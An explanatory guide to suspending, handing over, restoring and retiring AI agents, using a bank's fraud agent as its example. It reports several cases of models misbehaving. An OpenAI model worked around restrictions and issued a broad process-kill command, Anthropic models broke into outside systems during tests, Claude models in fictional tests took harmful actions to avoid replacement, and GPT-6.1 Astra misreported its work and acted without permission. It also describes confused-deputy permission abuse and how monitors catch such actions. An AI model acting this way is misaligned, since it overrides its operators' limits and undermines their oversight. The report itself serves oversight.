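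People who have relied on an agent may also have lost some of their skill. Reid and colleagues warn of this but don't measure it. The best-known measurement comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a study of four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma 28.4% of the time before it was introduced and 22.4% of the time afterwards.

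The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so something else may have caused part of the fall. Fraud analysis is also different work. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that analysts can go back to working unaided as well as they used to.

Reid and colleagues recommend keeping a share of decisions for people. If analysts handled 5% of alerts, or 500 a month, without seeing the agent's recommendation, the work would take 50 hours and give the bank a standard to compare the agent with. Only about five of those alerts would involve theft, so the bank should also give analysts old, confirmed thefts for practice.

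### Giving the work to another agent

A second agent can take over thousands of alerts at once, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the answers of hundreds of language models on two large sets of multiple-choice questions. On one set, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other set, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

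Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. A bank that replaces its agent's model with the best one from another vendor may therefore find that the two models' errors overlap more than it expected. These findings come from older models that answered test questions and took no actions, so they are only a rough guide to how many errors two current agents would share.

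The figures also can't be applied directly to a choice between two options. If two agents can only close an alert or investigate it, they always give the same answer when both are wrong. The bank needs to know how often they are wrong about the same alerts:

Thefts missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses

If two agents each miss 10% of thefts and their errors are independent, 1% of thefts get past both. If the second agent misses half of the thefts that the first one missed, 5% get past both. The bank should therefore run the second agent on the alerts that the first one got wrong before it transfers the work.

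Shared errors also affect tests in which one model marks another's work. Kim and colleagues found that the marking model overestimates the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marks wrong answers as correct when it would have made the same mistake. The bank should therefore test the replacement on cases with confirmed outcomes.

**Inherited records.** A new agent may also treat the old agent's mistakes as facts. Reid and colleagues describe an episode from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. One agent invented a list of 93 contacts, and another created an empty file with the list's name. Other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. Using models from different developers did not stop the error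 from spreading. At the bank, the fraud agent's old case notes should carry a label showing who wrote them and whether anyone has checked them.

**Combined permissions.** A second agent can restore a power that the bank has just taken from the first. Suppose the bank moves permission to close cases from the fraud agent to a case-management agent. If the case-management agent accepts requests from the fraud agent, the fraud agent can still get cases closed by asking. Security engineers call this a confused deputy. Reid and colleagues say that language models are especially prone to it because their training generally doesn't teach them to question whether the sender of an instruction has the authority to give it.

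The bank can test for this by having the restricted agent request a closure. The software should check every important action against the authority of the person or agent that originally asked for it. An agent that delegates a task should pass on only the permissions the task needs.

The transfer can also let agents do together what none of them may do alone. Suppose a bank's payments agent can send money only to recipients on an approved list, and the agent that takes over the fraud work can edit that list. Together they can add someone who wasn't on it and pay them, so the bank should check for such combinations before the transfer.

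### How agents treat a colleague that has failed

When several agents work together, the others might check a failing agent's work more closely without being told to. Chen (2026) tested this in *Trust Between AI Agents*, using a game in which checking costs money. Chen uses "trust" to mean only that an agent pays for fewer checks on its teammates than it would if it had no history with them.

Four agents have to find a four-part password, and each knows the answer to one part. In each round, an agent can do nothing, pay one of its four coins to see another agent's puzzle and solve it, or submit a password. A correct password frees all the surviving agents, while a wrong one eliminates the agent that submitted it. If nobody submits a password, the game eliminates one agent at random, so being too cautious is also dangerous.

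Three of the agents used the model under test. The fourth was a script that gave right or wrong answers on a fixed schedule. The other agents had to infer the script's errors from conflicting answers or failed passwords. Chen ran each model with and without a memory of earlier games. The table gives the average number of checks per game.

| Model | No memory of earlier games | Scripted partner always right | Scripted partner wrong in the first game only |
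|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

With a reliable partner, the first four models cut their checks by roughly 60% to 85%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. GPT-5.4-mini's checks fell by less, and it is unclear whether that fall is statistically significant, because the main results mark it as significant and the appendix on methods does not.

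A single failure by a partner in the first game led most of the models to check more in later games than they did with a partner that was always right. Sonnet checked almost as much in both cases, although Chen describes the effect as general. But when the partner failed in games four and five, after three games without an error, Sonnet's checks rose from 2.2 to 2.9 per game and Opus's from 1.3 to 2.5.

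The models also directed their extra checks differently. After the early failure, GPT-5.1 directed 48% of its checks at the partner that had failed, up from 7% without a history. Gemini 3.1 Pro's share rose from 3% to 28%. Opus and Sonnet continued to spread their checks across the whole team, including agents that had never made a mistake.

The timing of failures mattered as much as their number. Sonnet later aimed 57% of its checks at a partner that had failed in the first two games, but only 24% at one that had failed in games one and five. For Opus the figures were 53% and 37%. Models checked the partner less as it went on giving right answers, but after 11 games most still checked it more than a partner with a clean record.

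If a bank relies on agents to supervise each other, an agent that makes one serious error a week might attract less checking than one that makes two errors in a morning and then works perfectly. Agents may also waste time by continuing to check one that has been repaired or was never at fault. The bank should keep its own count of each agent's failures and enforce restrictions through permissions.

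Chen also argues that forcing agents to check everything is not a safety policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the most and had a survival rate of 44% in the games with failures, compared with 84% for GPT-5.1. Failing to submit a password caused 99% of its eliminations. But this result depends on the game's rules, which penalise delay severely. A bank can often leave a doubtful payment until the next day, so more checking would do less harm there. The puzzles were also simple arithmetic, and Chen ran each model only five to ten times per schedule.

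### Giving the work to conventional software, or to nobody

Some work doesn't need an agent. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to consider a fixed workflow, in which ordinary software sets the order of the steps and a language model carries out only some of them. The bank may not need a model at all for some alerts. A rule could close an alert if the customer has paid the same amount to the same recipient every month for a year. The rule would give the same answer every time, and the bank could test it on all its old alerts before using it.

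If such rules safely handled 40% of alerts, the human workload would fall from 1,000 hours to about 600, or four staff instead of seven. The real saving would probably be smaller, since the remaining alerts would be harder. Criminals can also learn fixed rules and adapt. Rules can't deal with situations their authors didn't foresee, so the software should pass anything unusual to a person.

The bank could also stop doing some of the work. Suppose only one in 20,000 alerts of a certain type involves a theft, and the average theft is $2,000. Checking such an alert prevents an average loss of at most $0.10, but six minutes of an analyst's time costs $6 at $60 an hour. Unless the law requires the check, the bank could switch off this type of alert. A named person should make that decision and set a date for reviewing it. Otherwise work can lapse when an agent is suspended, and the bank may not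 notice until customers complain.

### What happened when companies moved the work

Few companies publish enough detail to show whether they gave responsibilities to the right person, team or system. Three cases are still useful, although only one clearly involves an AI agent.

IBM's HR agent, AskHR, answers employees' questions and completes routine tasks. IBM says the agent handles 94% of common requests and passes the rest to people. This is a sensible division, but it could make the agent difficult to suspend. Without it, HR staff would receive nearly 17 times as many requests. Their hours would rise by less, because the extra requests would be the routine ones. If a difficult request takes ten times as long as a routine one, their workload would be about two and a half times what it is now.

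Commonwealth Bank in Australia shows what can go wrong when a company removes people too early. In July 2025 it announced it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot to answer calls. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that call volumes were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank reversed the cuts and admitted it had not adequately considered all the relevant business factors.

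The bank's figure of 2,000 calls a week was hard to reconcile with cutting 45 jobs. At six minutes each, those calls would take 200 hours a week, the work of about six people. To account for 45 jobs of 35 hours a week, each call would have had to take about 47 minutes. The bot was automation, but it may not count as an agent, because it isn't clear from the public statements whether it could carry out a series of actions.

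The Starbucks system, an app for counting milk, syrups and other drink ingredients, was not an agent in this sense either. Starbucks introduced it across North America in September 2025. Staff pointed a tablet at the shelves, and the app identified the items with cameras and laser sensors, according to TechRadar. Engadget's *Starbucks abandons its AI inventory tool after only nine months* cites a Reuters report that the app often miscounted or missed items, or confused similar types of milk.

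Starbucks told NomadGo, which built its AI inventory app, on 3 April 2026 that it would withdraw the app (Stanciuc, 2026), and the decision became public in May. Starbucks confirmed to Fortune (2026) that it was moving to a single way of counting stock. It returned the work to its staff, which was probably easier because they had never stopped counting other kinds of stock by hand. The company had tested the app for years before the national launch (Cunningham, 2026), so a long trial did not prevent its failure at full scale. Starbucks has not published error rates or the time staff now spend counting, so outsiders can't tell whether the manual method is more accurate or cheaper.

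### Handing authority over

When an organisation reassigns work, it should give the recipient new permissions that cover only the reassigned tasks. If the bank gave the fraud agent's account to its replacement, the replacement would inherit any excessive access, and the logs would not show clearly which agent did what.

The bank also has to transfer unfinished cases. It should list what the old agent has done in each case, what it has started but not completed, and the next deadline. A form with required fields is safer than a written summary. Reid and colleagues give the example of an agent that passes a travel request to another in ordinary prose, leaving out the departure airport and ticket class. The second agent assumes that the traveller is an executive at head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong city. Empty fields in a form would have made it stop and ask.

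Setting a time for the switch prevents a case from being handled twice or missed. If the bank transfers authority at 18:00, the old agent should lose permission to close cases then, and the new recipient should gain it. The analysts need to know beforehand, since they could mistake an unexplained rise in their workload for a fault in the monitoring system.

### Restoring authority

The bank should write down its conditions for returning the work to the agent on the day it imposes the restriction. Otherwise, managers facing a growing backlog may bring the agent back before anyone has fixed it. The conditions should include a retest of the behaviour that failed, enough error-free cases to support the decision, and confirmation that the new controls work. Some responsibilities need not return to the agent, especially if software or people now handle them better.

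In parallel running, the repaired agent works through live alerts and records what it would do, but analysts make the real decisions and neither side sees the other's answers. This puts no customers at risk. Suppose the agent and the analysts handle the same 1,000 alerts and disagree on 60. A senior investigator, who doesn't know which answer came from whom, finds that the agent was right in 25 cases and the analysts in 35. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur about a quarter of the time, so the result doesn't show that the agent is worse.

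The investigator should also count missed thefts and false alarms separately. The 940 cases on which both agreed may still contain thefts that both missed. Parallel running tests only the agent's judgement, so the bank has to test on a copy of its systems whether the agent closes the right case in the right way.

The bank can then return the work in stages, starting with a small share of low-value alerts that it can easily reopen. This limits the damage from a bad repair, but it provides little evidence of whether the repair worked. If the agent gets 5% of alerts in the first month, it will handle 500, of which about five are thefts. An agent that catches only 60% of thefts would catch all five about 8% of the time, while one that catches 90% would miss at least one 41% of the time. The bank should therefore move to the next stage after the agent has handled a set number of known thefts,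 including planted ones, rather than after a set number of weeks. Until the last stage is over, the bank should also keep enough analysts to take the work back.

**A paused model at OpenAI.** The clearest published example of a retest concerns a model that OpenAI built to work alone for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that, during limited internal use, the model sometimes worked around restrictions to finish a task. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this behaviour, and controls that judged one action at a time did not stop it.

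OpenAI paused the model and turned the observed failures into new tests. It found that the model became worse at retaining instructions during long tasks, and trained it to retain them. It also gave users a better view of what the model had done, and built a monitor that follows the whole task and can pause it until a user decides whether to continue.

OpenAI then used the new safeguards while replaying a small set of the cases in which the model had misbehaved. They caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access inside the company. Several weeks later, when it published its account on 20 July 2026, it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

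This follows most of the steps that a bank would need, but the evidence is limited. OpenAI doesn't report how many replays it ran, their catch rate or the dates of the pause. It acknowledges that the replays may not reproduce the original behaviour, partly because the reconstructed conditions are imperfect. OpenAI also graded the missed actions itself. One was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop on one machine, which failed only because the machine had stalled. An organisation that grades near misses by what could have happened might have rated this one as more serious.

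The replay mainly tested whether the safeguards could catch the model, rather than whether the model still attempted forbidden actions. If the bank's fraud agent still tries to close cases it shouldn't after a repair, the bank might let it resume its other work but keep its permission to close cases switched off.

Anthropic paused several activities after its models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and it set separate conditions for resuming each one. It had also frozen changes to its training environments in the spring, before it knew about those incidents.

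| Activity | Condition for resuming | Position on 31 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity tests inside Anthropic | Live monitoring that blocks escape attempts, and stronger isolation for high-risk tests | Resumed after a brief pause |
| Cybersecurity tests by outside partners | Isolation from the internet by default, advance checks of the test environment, explicit limits in the instructions, and live monitoring | Resumed |
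| Higher-risk training environments | Similar monitoring adapted for training, with manual review or an improved monitor for some | Most training resumed after several weeks, but some environments still paused |
| Changes to training environments, frozen for about a month from April | A new certificate for every repaired environment | Freeze over |

Setting a separate condition for each paused system lets safe work resume without waiting for the most difficult cases. During the spring freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated each one only after a repair. Similarly, OpenAI kept many training and test workloads for its Astra models paused until they moved to environments that met a stricter security standard, and it moved safety work first. If a bank with 100 agents on one platform finds a shared fault, it could return each agent to service when that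 agent passes its own check.

Anthropic's later tests show why a replacement model also needs retesting. Anthropic simulated the situation in which Claude Mythos 5 had published harmful software. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. In each of those runs, the newer models first stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the results may not predict what they would do on real systems. But if a bank tolerates no failures for a particular action, a fall from 80% to 30% would not be enough for it to restore an agent's authority to take that action.

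## How is an agent retired?

After a review, the bank may keep the agent in use, perhaps with fewer permissions, or remove it permanently. Some agents could be repaired but are not worth the cost, so the bank needs a way to compare repair with removal.

### Repair or retire?

Suppose the bank has an agent that updates customers' contact details. It handles 1,000 tasks a month, each worth $4 to the bank after the cost of running the model. Supervision costs $1,500 a month. Each failure costs $150 on average, for example because a new card goes to the wrong address. At a failure rate of *f*,

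Monthly gain = 1,000 × $4 − $1,500 − 1,000 × *f* × $150

At a 2% failure rate, the agent fails 20 times a month and loses the bank $500. It breaks even at between 16 and 17 failures ($2,500 ÷ $150), a rate of about 1.7%.

The $4 should reflect what the task would cost by the next-cheapest method. Money already spent on building the agent doesn't count, because retirement won't recover it.

If a $6,000 repair cut the failure rate to 1%, the bank would gain $1,000 a month from the agent and recover the cost of the repair in six months. If the repair has a 60% chance of working, and the bank retires the agent when the repair fails, the expected gain over a year is 0.6 × $12,000 − $6,000 = $1,200. If the chance is below 50%, the bank should retire the agent straight away. Halving the supervision would save $750 a month, but five extra failures a month would cancel the saving.

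The failure rate is uncertain too. Twenty failures in 1,000 tasks are consistent with a true rate of about 1.2% to 3.1%, so one bad month doesn't prove that the agent loses money. The bank could wait for another month's results if it can afford to lose about $500 more.

A breached floor overrides this calculation, in which enough good work can offset any failure. Suppose the agent's failure rate falls to 1%, but it sends one customer's file to a stranger. Counted at $150, that breach would hardly reduce the monthly gain. But $150 is the average cost of an ordinary failure, and a leaked file could cost far more. Much of that cost would fall on the customer, who gets none of the gain. The bank therefore can't leave the agent running as it is, however much it earns. It has to either repair the agent and show that it now meets the floor, or retire it.

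Organisations retire some agents because they are no longer used, even if they haven't failed. AWS's *AGENTSUS03-BP04 Decommission unused agents and prevent agent sprawl* recommends tracking how often each agent runs and asking owners about their idle agents. The owner should first consider whether the agent is seasonal, since one that prepares tax forms or helps after a disaster is idle for most of the year. *Agent Decommissioning*, a January 2026 page from the FSI Agent Governance Framework, calls for a review after 90 days without activity. The framework is an unofficial guide for financial firms and has no regulatory force.

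*AI Agent Offboarding* (Carter, 2026) lists further signs that an agent should be retired, such as staff routinely correcting it or working around it, or connections to other systems that nobody can explain. Unexplained connections are a good reason to retire an agent, but they also make shutting it down riskier.

### The shutdown, step by step

The steps below combine advice from AWS, IT Brew's interviews, Carter and *Agent Decommissioning*. None of these sources reports how well its advice works in practice.

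| Step | Fault it prevents |
|---|---|
| 1. Map what depends on the agent | Another process stops because it needs the agent's output |
| 2. Stop new work | Cases keep arriving at an agent that can't handle them |
| 3. Finish or cancel open work | A case stays half done, or someone does part of it twice |
| 4. Revoke credentials | An attacker or a forgotten process uses the agent's access |
| 5. Sort its memory and stored data | Customers' data stays in a database that nobody looks after |
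| 6. Archive the records, then delete the rest | The bank loses evidence, or can't restore the agent if it has to |
| 7. Tell users | Staff assume that the agent still does the work |
| 8. Check that no access or activity remains | The agent is retired on paper but still running |

Guy Bourgault of Concentrix told IT Brew that he would audit the agent's last 60 days of activity before switching it off. The audit compares people's beliefs about the agent with the records, including how people start it, which documents it uses and which other agents it interacts with. A 60-day audit has about a one-in-three chance of missing a job that runs once a quarter and will probably miss a yearly one, so the bank should also search a full year of logs for rare tasks.

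Carter also suggests switching the agent off for a week in a low-risk part of the work, as a practical test. The bank could have analysts handle one type of low-value alert without the fraud agent. This might reveal a dependency that nobody had recorded, such as a weekly report that counts the agent's case notes.

The bank has to stop new work from reaching an agent before it revokes the agent's credentials. If it revokes the fraud agent's access while the monitoring system still sends it alerts, about 330 alerts a day will pile up in a queue that nobody reads, and about three of them will be thefts. The bank also has to switch off scheduled jobs and webhooks, which are automatic messages that start work when something happens in another system. AWS wants software, rather than a checklist, to carry out the steps of a planned shutdown.

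Open cases are most dangerous when the agent has acted but not yet recorded the action. If a bank's payments agent has sent a refund without recording it, whoever takes over the case may send the refund again. An agent that is working reliably can finish its open cases by a set deadline. If the bank is retiring the agent for misconduct, a person should take over the cases and check the steps the agent has already completed.

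Shanti Greene of the software company AnswerRocket recommends giving every agent its own key to each outside service. He wants to trace unexpected charges to one agent, but separate keys also make retirement easier. If five agents share a key, revoking it to retire one also cuts off the other four, so an organisation may be tempted to leave it active. Greene has also used an access broker, software that grants access on demand so that the agent never holds the credential.

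Some access remains after an agent's account is deleted. Will Pocknell of the technology company Insight gives the example of an agent that has an identity in Entra, Microsoft's system for managing accounts, and uses it to reach Google Cloud. The connection works because a setting in Google Cloud accepts credentials from Entra, and someone has to remove that setting as well.

An agent's memory may be in a separate database that remains after the agent is retired. Carter sorts stored data into records that regulations require the organisation to keep, working material to archive, and temporary context to delete. The organisation has to sort the data before deleting any of it. Otherwise a bank, for example, may destroy the evidence for an open complaint, or leave old customer notes where the next agent will find them and treat them as current.

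IT Brew's interviewees disagree about how much of a retired agent to keep. Bourgault would deactivate the agent but keep its instructions, reference documents and guardrails, so that the organisation can restore it quickly. Pocknell describes a clean-up so thorough that it is almost as if the agent had never existed. The bank can largely meet both aims by removing whatever lets the agent act, such as credentials, scheduled jobs and connections, and archiving records such as its instructions and logs. The archive must not contain a working key, or restoring the agent would restore its access too.

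The archive should also include why the agent was retired. AWS recommends that teams search the register of agents before they build a new agent. A team that finds a retired fraud agent there needs to know whether the agent failed or became too expensive.

Staff need notice before the shutdown as well as a message when it is complete. *Agent Decommissioning* has a template that covers the reason, the dates, the effect on users, the alternatives and a person to contact.

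For the last step, Carter recommends checking account lists for remaining permissions, testing that systems reject the old credentials, and looking for unexpected updates in business records. A rejected request shows that the access is gone, but also that a job somewhere is still trying to use it. The bank has to keep watching for longer than the longest gap between the agent's scheduled jobs, which means more than a month if the agent produced a monthly report.

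### Planned and emergency retirement

*Agent Decommissioning* sorts agents into three zones. In Zone 1 the agent's creator can retire it alone, while in Zone 2 a manager and the owner of the software environment must agree. The table compares the strictest planned procedure, for Zone 3, with the emergency one.

| | Planned retirement, Zone 3 | Emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | A governance committee approves in advance | The committee hears about it within 24 hours |
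| Notice to users | At least 30 days | None |
| Access | Ends after the notice and a transition plan | Ends within an hour |
| Evidence | Staff export it after disabling the agent | Staff secure all logs within an hour |
| Decision to retire | Before the shutdown | Within seven days, with repair still possible |

An emergency retirement therefore starts as a suspension. The framework is inconsistent here, because its list of triggers requires decommissioning after every security incident, while its timetable allows for repair. The timetable makes more sense, since the first report may be wrong or the cause may be easy to fix. Seven days may be too short to find the cause, especially if customers report thefts late. The bank can then extend the suspension without deciding to retire the agent.

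Staff have to map an agent's dependencies beforehand because they won't have time during an emergency. AWS treats the register of agents, which lists those dependencies, as an input to emergency response. An emergency switch that blocks only some actions can also reduce the disruption. Carter describes one that stops an agent from changing customer records, posting in regulated channels or sending messages to customers. If the fraud agent's only fault is writing false notes, the bank could block the notes at once and let the agent keep reading alerts while staff arrange a replacement. If the agent may be leaking data, the bank also has to cut off its reading access.

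After the emergency, the bank still has to complete the steps it skipped. It also has to find and correct the agent's bad records, which may have spread to other systems.

### When the developer withdraws the model

A bank can also lose an agent that works well if the supplier retires the model it runs on. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic announced that on 22 January 2027 it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 from its API, the interface through which customers' software calls the model. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, and requests to a retired model fail. The date may differ for customers who use Claude through another company's cloud, such as Amazon Bedrock, which sets its own retirement dates.

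Anthropic advises customers to test replacements well before a model's retirement date. Sixty days' notice leaves little time to do this for the fraud agent. If the bank's customers take two months to report a theft, a live comparison that starts on the day of the notice will produce its first complete results just as the old model is retired. The bank should therefore test replacements first on old alerts whose outcomes it knows, and try new models before it receives a notice.

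The bank also has to complete any replays of old cases while the agent's model is still available. *Agent Decommissioning* would have the bank preserve a disabled Zone 3 agent for seven to ten years, but the preserved agent cannot run without its model. The bank could still use the logs to see what the agent did.

Moving an agent to a new model can break it at once. Anthropic's newer models reject requests that change the randomness setting from its default, so an agent that sets it to zero would get an error after moving from Opus 4.5 to the recommended replacement, Opus 5.5. Private DevOps' *The change, and the date that matters* (2026), a vendor's blog post, warns that a new model may also refuse different requests or format its tool calls differently without causing any error in the logs. The vendor has a commercial interest in migration work, but the warning fits what Pan and colleagues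 heard from teams whose agents broke when they changed models.

The recommended replacement can change while the bank is testing it. In July 2026, according to Private DevOps, OpenAI recommended GPT-5.5 as the replacement for o3, which was due to leave its API on 11 December. By late November, *OpenAI API models*, a volunteer-maintained list on endoflife.date, named GPT-6.1 Sol instead. A bank that had tested GPT-5.5 in the summer could still use its results while that model remained available, but it would have to move again sooner than if it had switched to GPT-6.1 Sol.

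In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer asks whether a model's general name will keep working after OpenAI shuts down the dated version, and which model the name would then refer to. If it referred to a different model, the bank's test results would not cover that model.

OpenAI announced on 1 October 2026 that it would remove GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.3-Codex from its API six months later, on 1 April 2027. Fine-tuned versions, which customers have trained further on their own examples, end on the same day as the original model. A bank that had fine-tuned one of these models for its agent would have to repeat both the training and the tests on a new model.

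A model can be retired from one product and remain available in another. Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* reports that subscribers would lose GPT-5.5 in these three products on 14 October 2026, while developers could still use it through the API. A Codex programming agent signed in with a subscription could therefore lose the model while an identical agent signed in with an API key kept it.

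新智元's Chinese commentary *永别了，GPT-5.5* ("Farewell, GPT-5.5", 2026) overlooks the difference and warns that every background agent running on the model would stop on the day of the change. Both articles describe OpenAI's plan in advance, so neither shows that the change happened on schedule.

OpenAI had done the same with an earlier model, GPT-5.4. According to *Белешке о издању* (2026), the Serbian version of its release notes, subscribers would lose access to the model in Codex on 31 August, but it would remain in the API. OpenAI told customers to update their default settings, custom agents and scheduled tasks before then. Scheduled tasks are easy to miss because they may fail when nobody is watching.

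新智元 also argues that forced moves to newer models raise costs, because these models generate more text while reasoning. Whether costs rise depends on the replacement. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its suggested replacement for GPT-5.4 mini, by 80% in July. But a more expensive model could make an agent lose money even if its work is as good as before. If a new model costs an extra $0.50 per task, the contact-details agent's break-even failure rate falls from 1.7% to 1.3%, so an agent that fails 1.5% of the time would no longer be profitable.

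A model's withdrawal date also affects whether to repair or retire an agent that uses it. A $6,000 repair that takes six months to pay for itself is a poor investment if the model has four months left, unless the repair will still work with the next model. A corrected permission would still work, but instructions reworded to suit the current model might not.

Developers can misjudge how much people depend on a model. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5, then brought it back after some subscribers asked for more time to move their work. On 29 January 2026, the company announced that it would retire the model again on 13 February (OpenAI, 2026).

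### What Anthropic has promised for retired models

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises that, for at least as long as the company exists, it will keep the weights of every model it releases publicly or makes significant use of internally. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and Anthropic could use them to run the model again. Anthropic also promises to interview each model about its development and use when retiring it, and to record any preferences the model expresses about future models, but it does not promise to act on them.

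Anthropic gives four reasons:

- In fictional tests, some Claude models took harmful actions to avoid replacement. Claude Opus 4 mostly argued for its survival by ethical means, but behaved worse when the test left it no other option.
- Some users value a particular model even after a better one appears.
- Researchers can learn from comparing old models with new ones.
- Models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally, which Anthropic calls the most speculative reason.

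The first reason also applies to organisations that use agents. The tests used fictional scenarios and don't show that a fraud agent would resist retirement. The bank can still guard against that possibility by using its own systems to revoke the agent's access, rather than relying on the agent to shut itself down.

Anthropic tried the interview on Claude Sonnet 3.6 before retiring the model. The model's responses about its retirement were generally neutral and included requests for a standard interview procedure and for more help for users attached to a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and published a support page.

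Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that paying users of its chat service can still use the model, and that developers can apply for access through the API. In the interview, the model expressed an interest in sharing its reflections, so Anthropic gave it a newsletter and planned to publish its essays there weekly for at least three months. Staff review and post the essays but don't edit them. Anthropic has not committed to doing the same for other models, and it retired seven more from its API between February and November 2026.

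Some critics question Anthropic's claim that it can't keep every model available because the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models. A commenter on *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks how OpenAI can then offer around 100 models in its API. OpenAI's example shows that a developer can offer many models at once, but not that doing so is cheap, and OpenAI is also withdrawing old models. Another commenter suggests restarting old models from time to time. The reply is that this would have most of the costs of running them permanently and few of the benefits. The commenter doubts this because most of the expense comes from serving millions of users.

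In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz praises Anthropic's commitments to preserve model weights for going further than any he has seen from other developers, but he wants practical ways to keep some access to old models. Access also matters to deployers, because preserved weights alone don't help a bank whose agent has stopped working. Anthropic hasn't promised to run a retired model for a customer who needs to investigate an old decision.

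The headline of The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* makes a different criticism. An interview can give the false impression that a model's answers reveal stable wishes, and Anthropic acknowledges that the context can bias those answers. The safety argument does not require models to have feelings, because a model without them could still behave badly under threat of replacement. However, neither of Anthropic's announcements reports a test of whether the commitments change how models behave, which the argument does require.

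### Withholding a model before release

In late September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and more likely to go ahead without asking permission or to use outside tools when this might be unsafe (Mint, *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*).

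The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at completing difficult tasks alone. It also showed less "laziness", meaning it gave up less easily when a task became hard. Jain described a trade-off between this persistence and staying within authority. OpenAI confirmed the decision not to release the model, and *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*, in the Otago Daily Times, quotes Jain as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on authority and on reporting its work. OpenAI treated this bar as a minimum that the model's other strengths couldn't offset. The press reports include no scores or thresholds, so outsiders can't tell how far short the model fell.

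Withholding a model is much easier than retiring one. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer had built an agent on it, so it had no outside users to warn and no customers' agents to move. A bank has a similar advantage if it rejects an agent during a pilot, before other processes depend on it.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that OpenAI hopes to build future GPT-6 models on the same base model (the version that developers shape with further training) as the cancelled one, and is investigating what caused the problems. The faults could reappear if they came from the base model rather than the later training. Similarly, if the bank retired an agent but reused its instructions or tools in a new one, the old fault could return, so the bank would have to test the new agent for it.

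OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports the company's claims that the new model follows directions more closely when producing documents and is more efficient at difficult tasks. The article does not say whether the model uses the same base as GPT-6.1 Astra, or how it scored on the two problems that stopped the earlier release.
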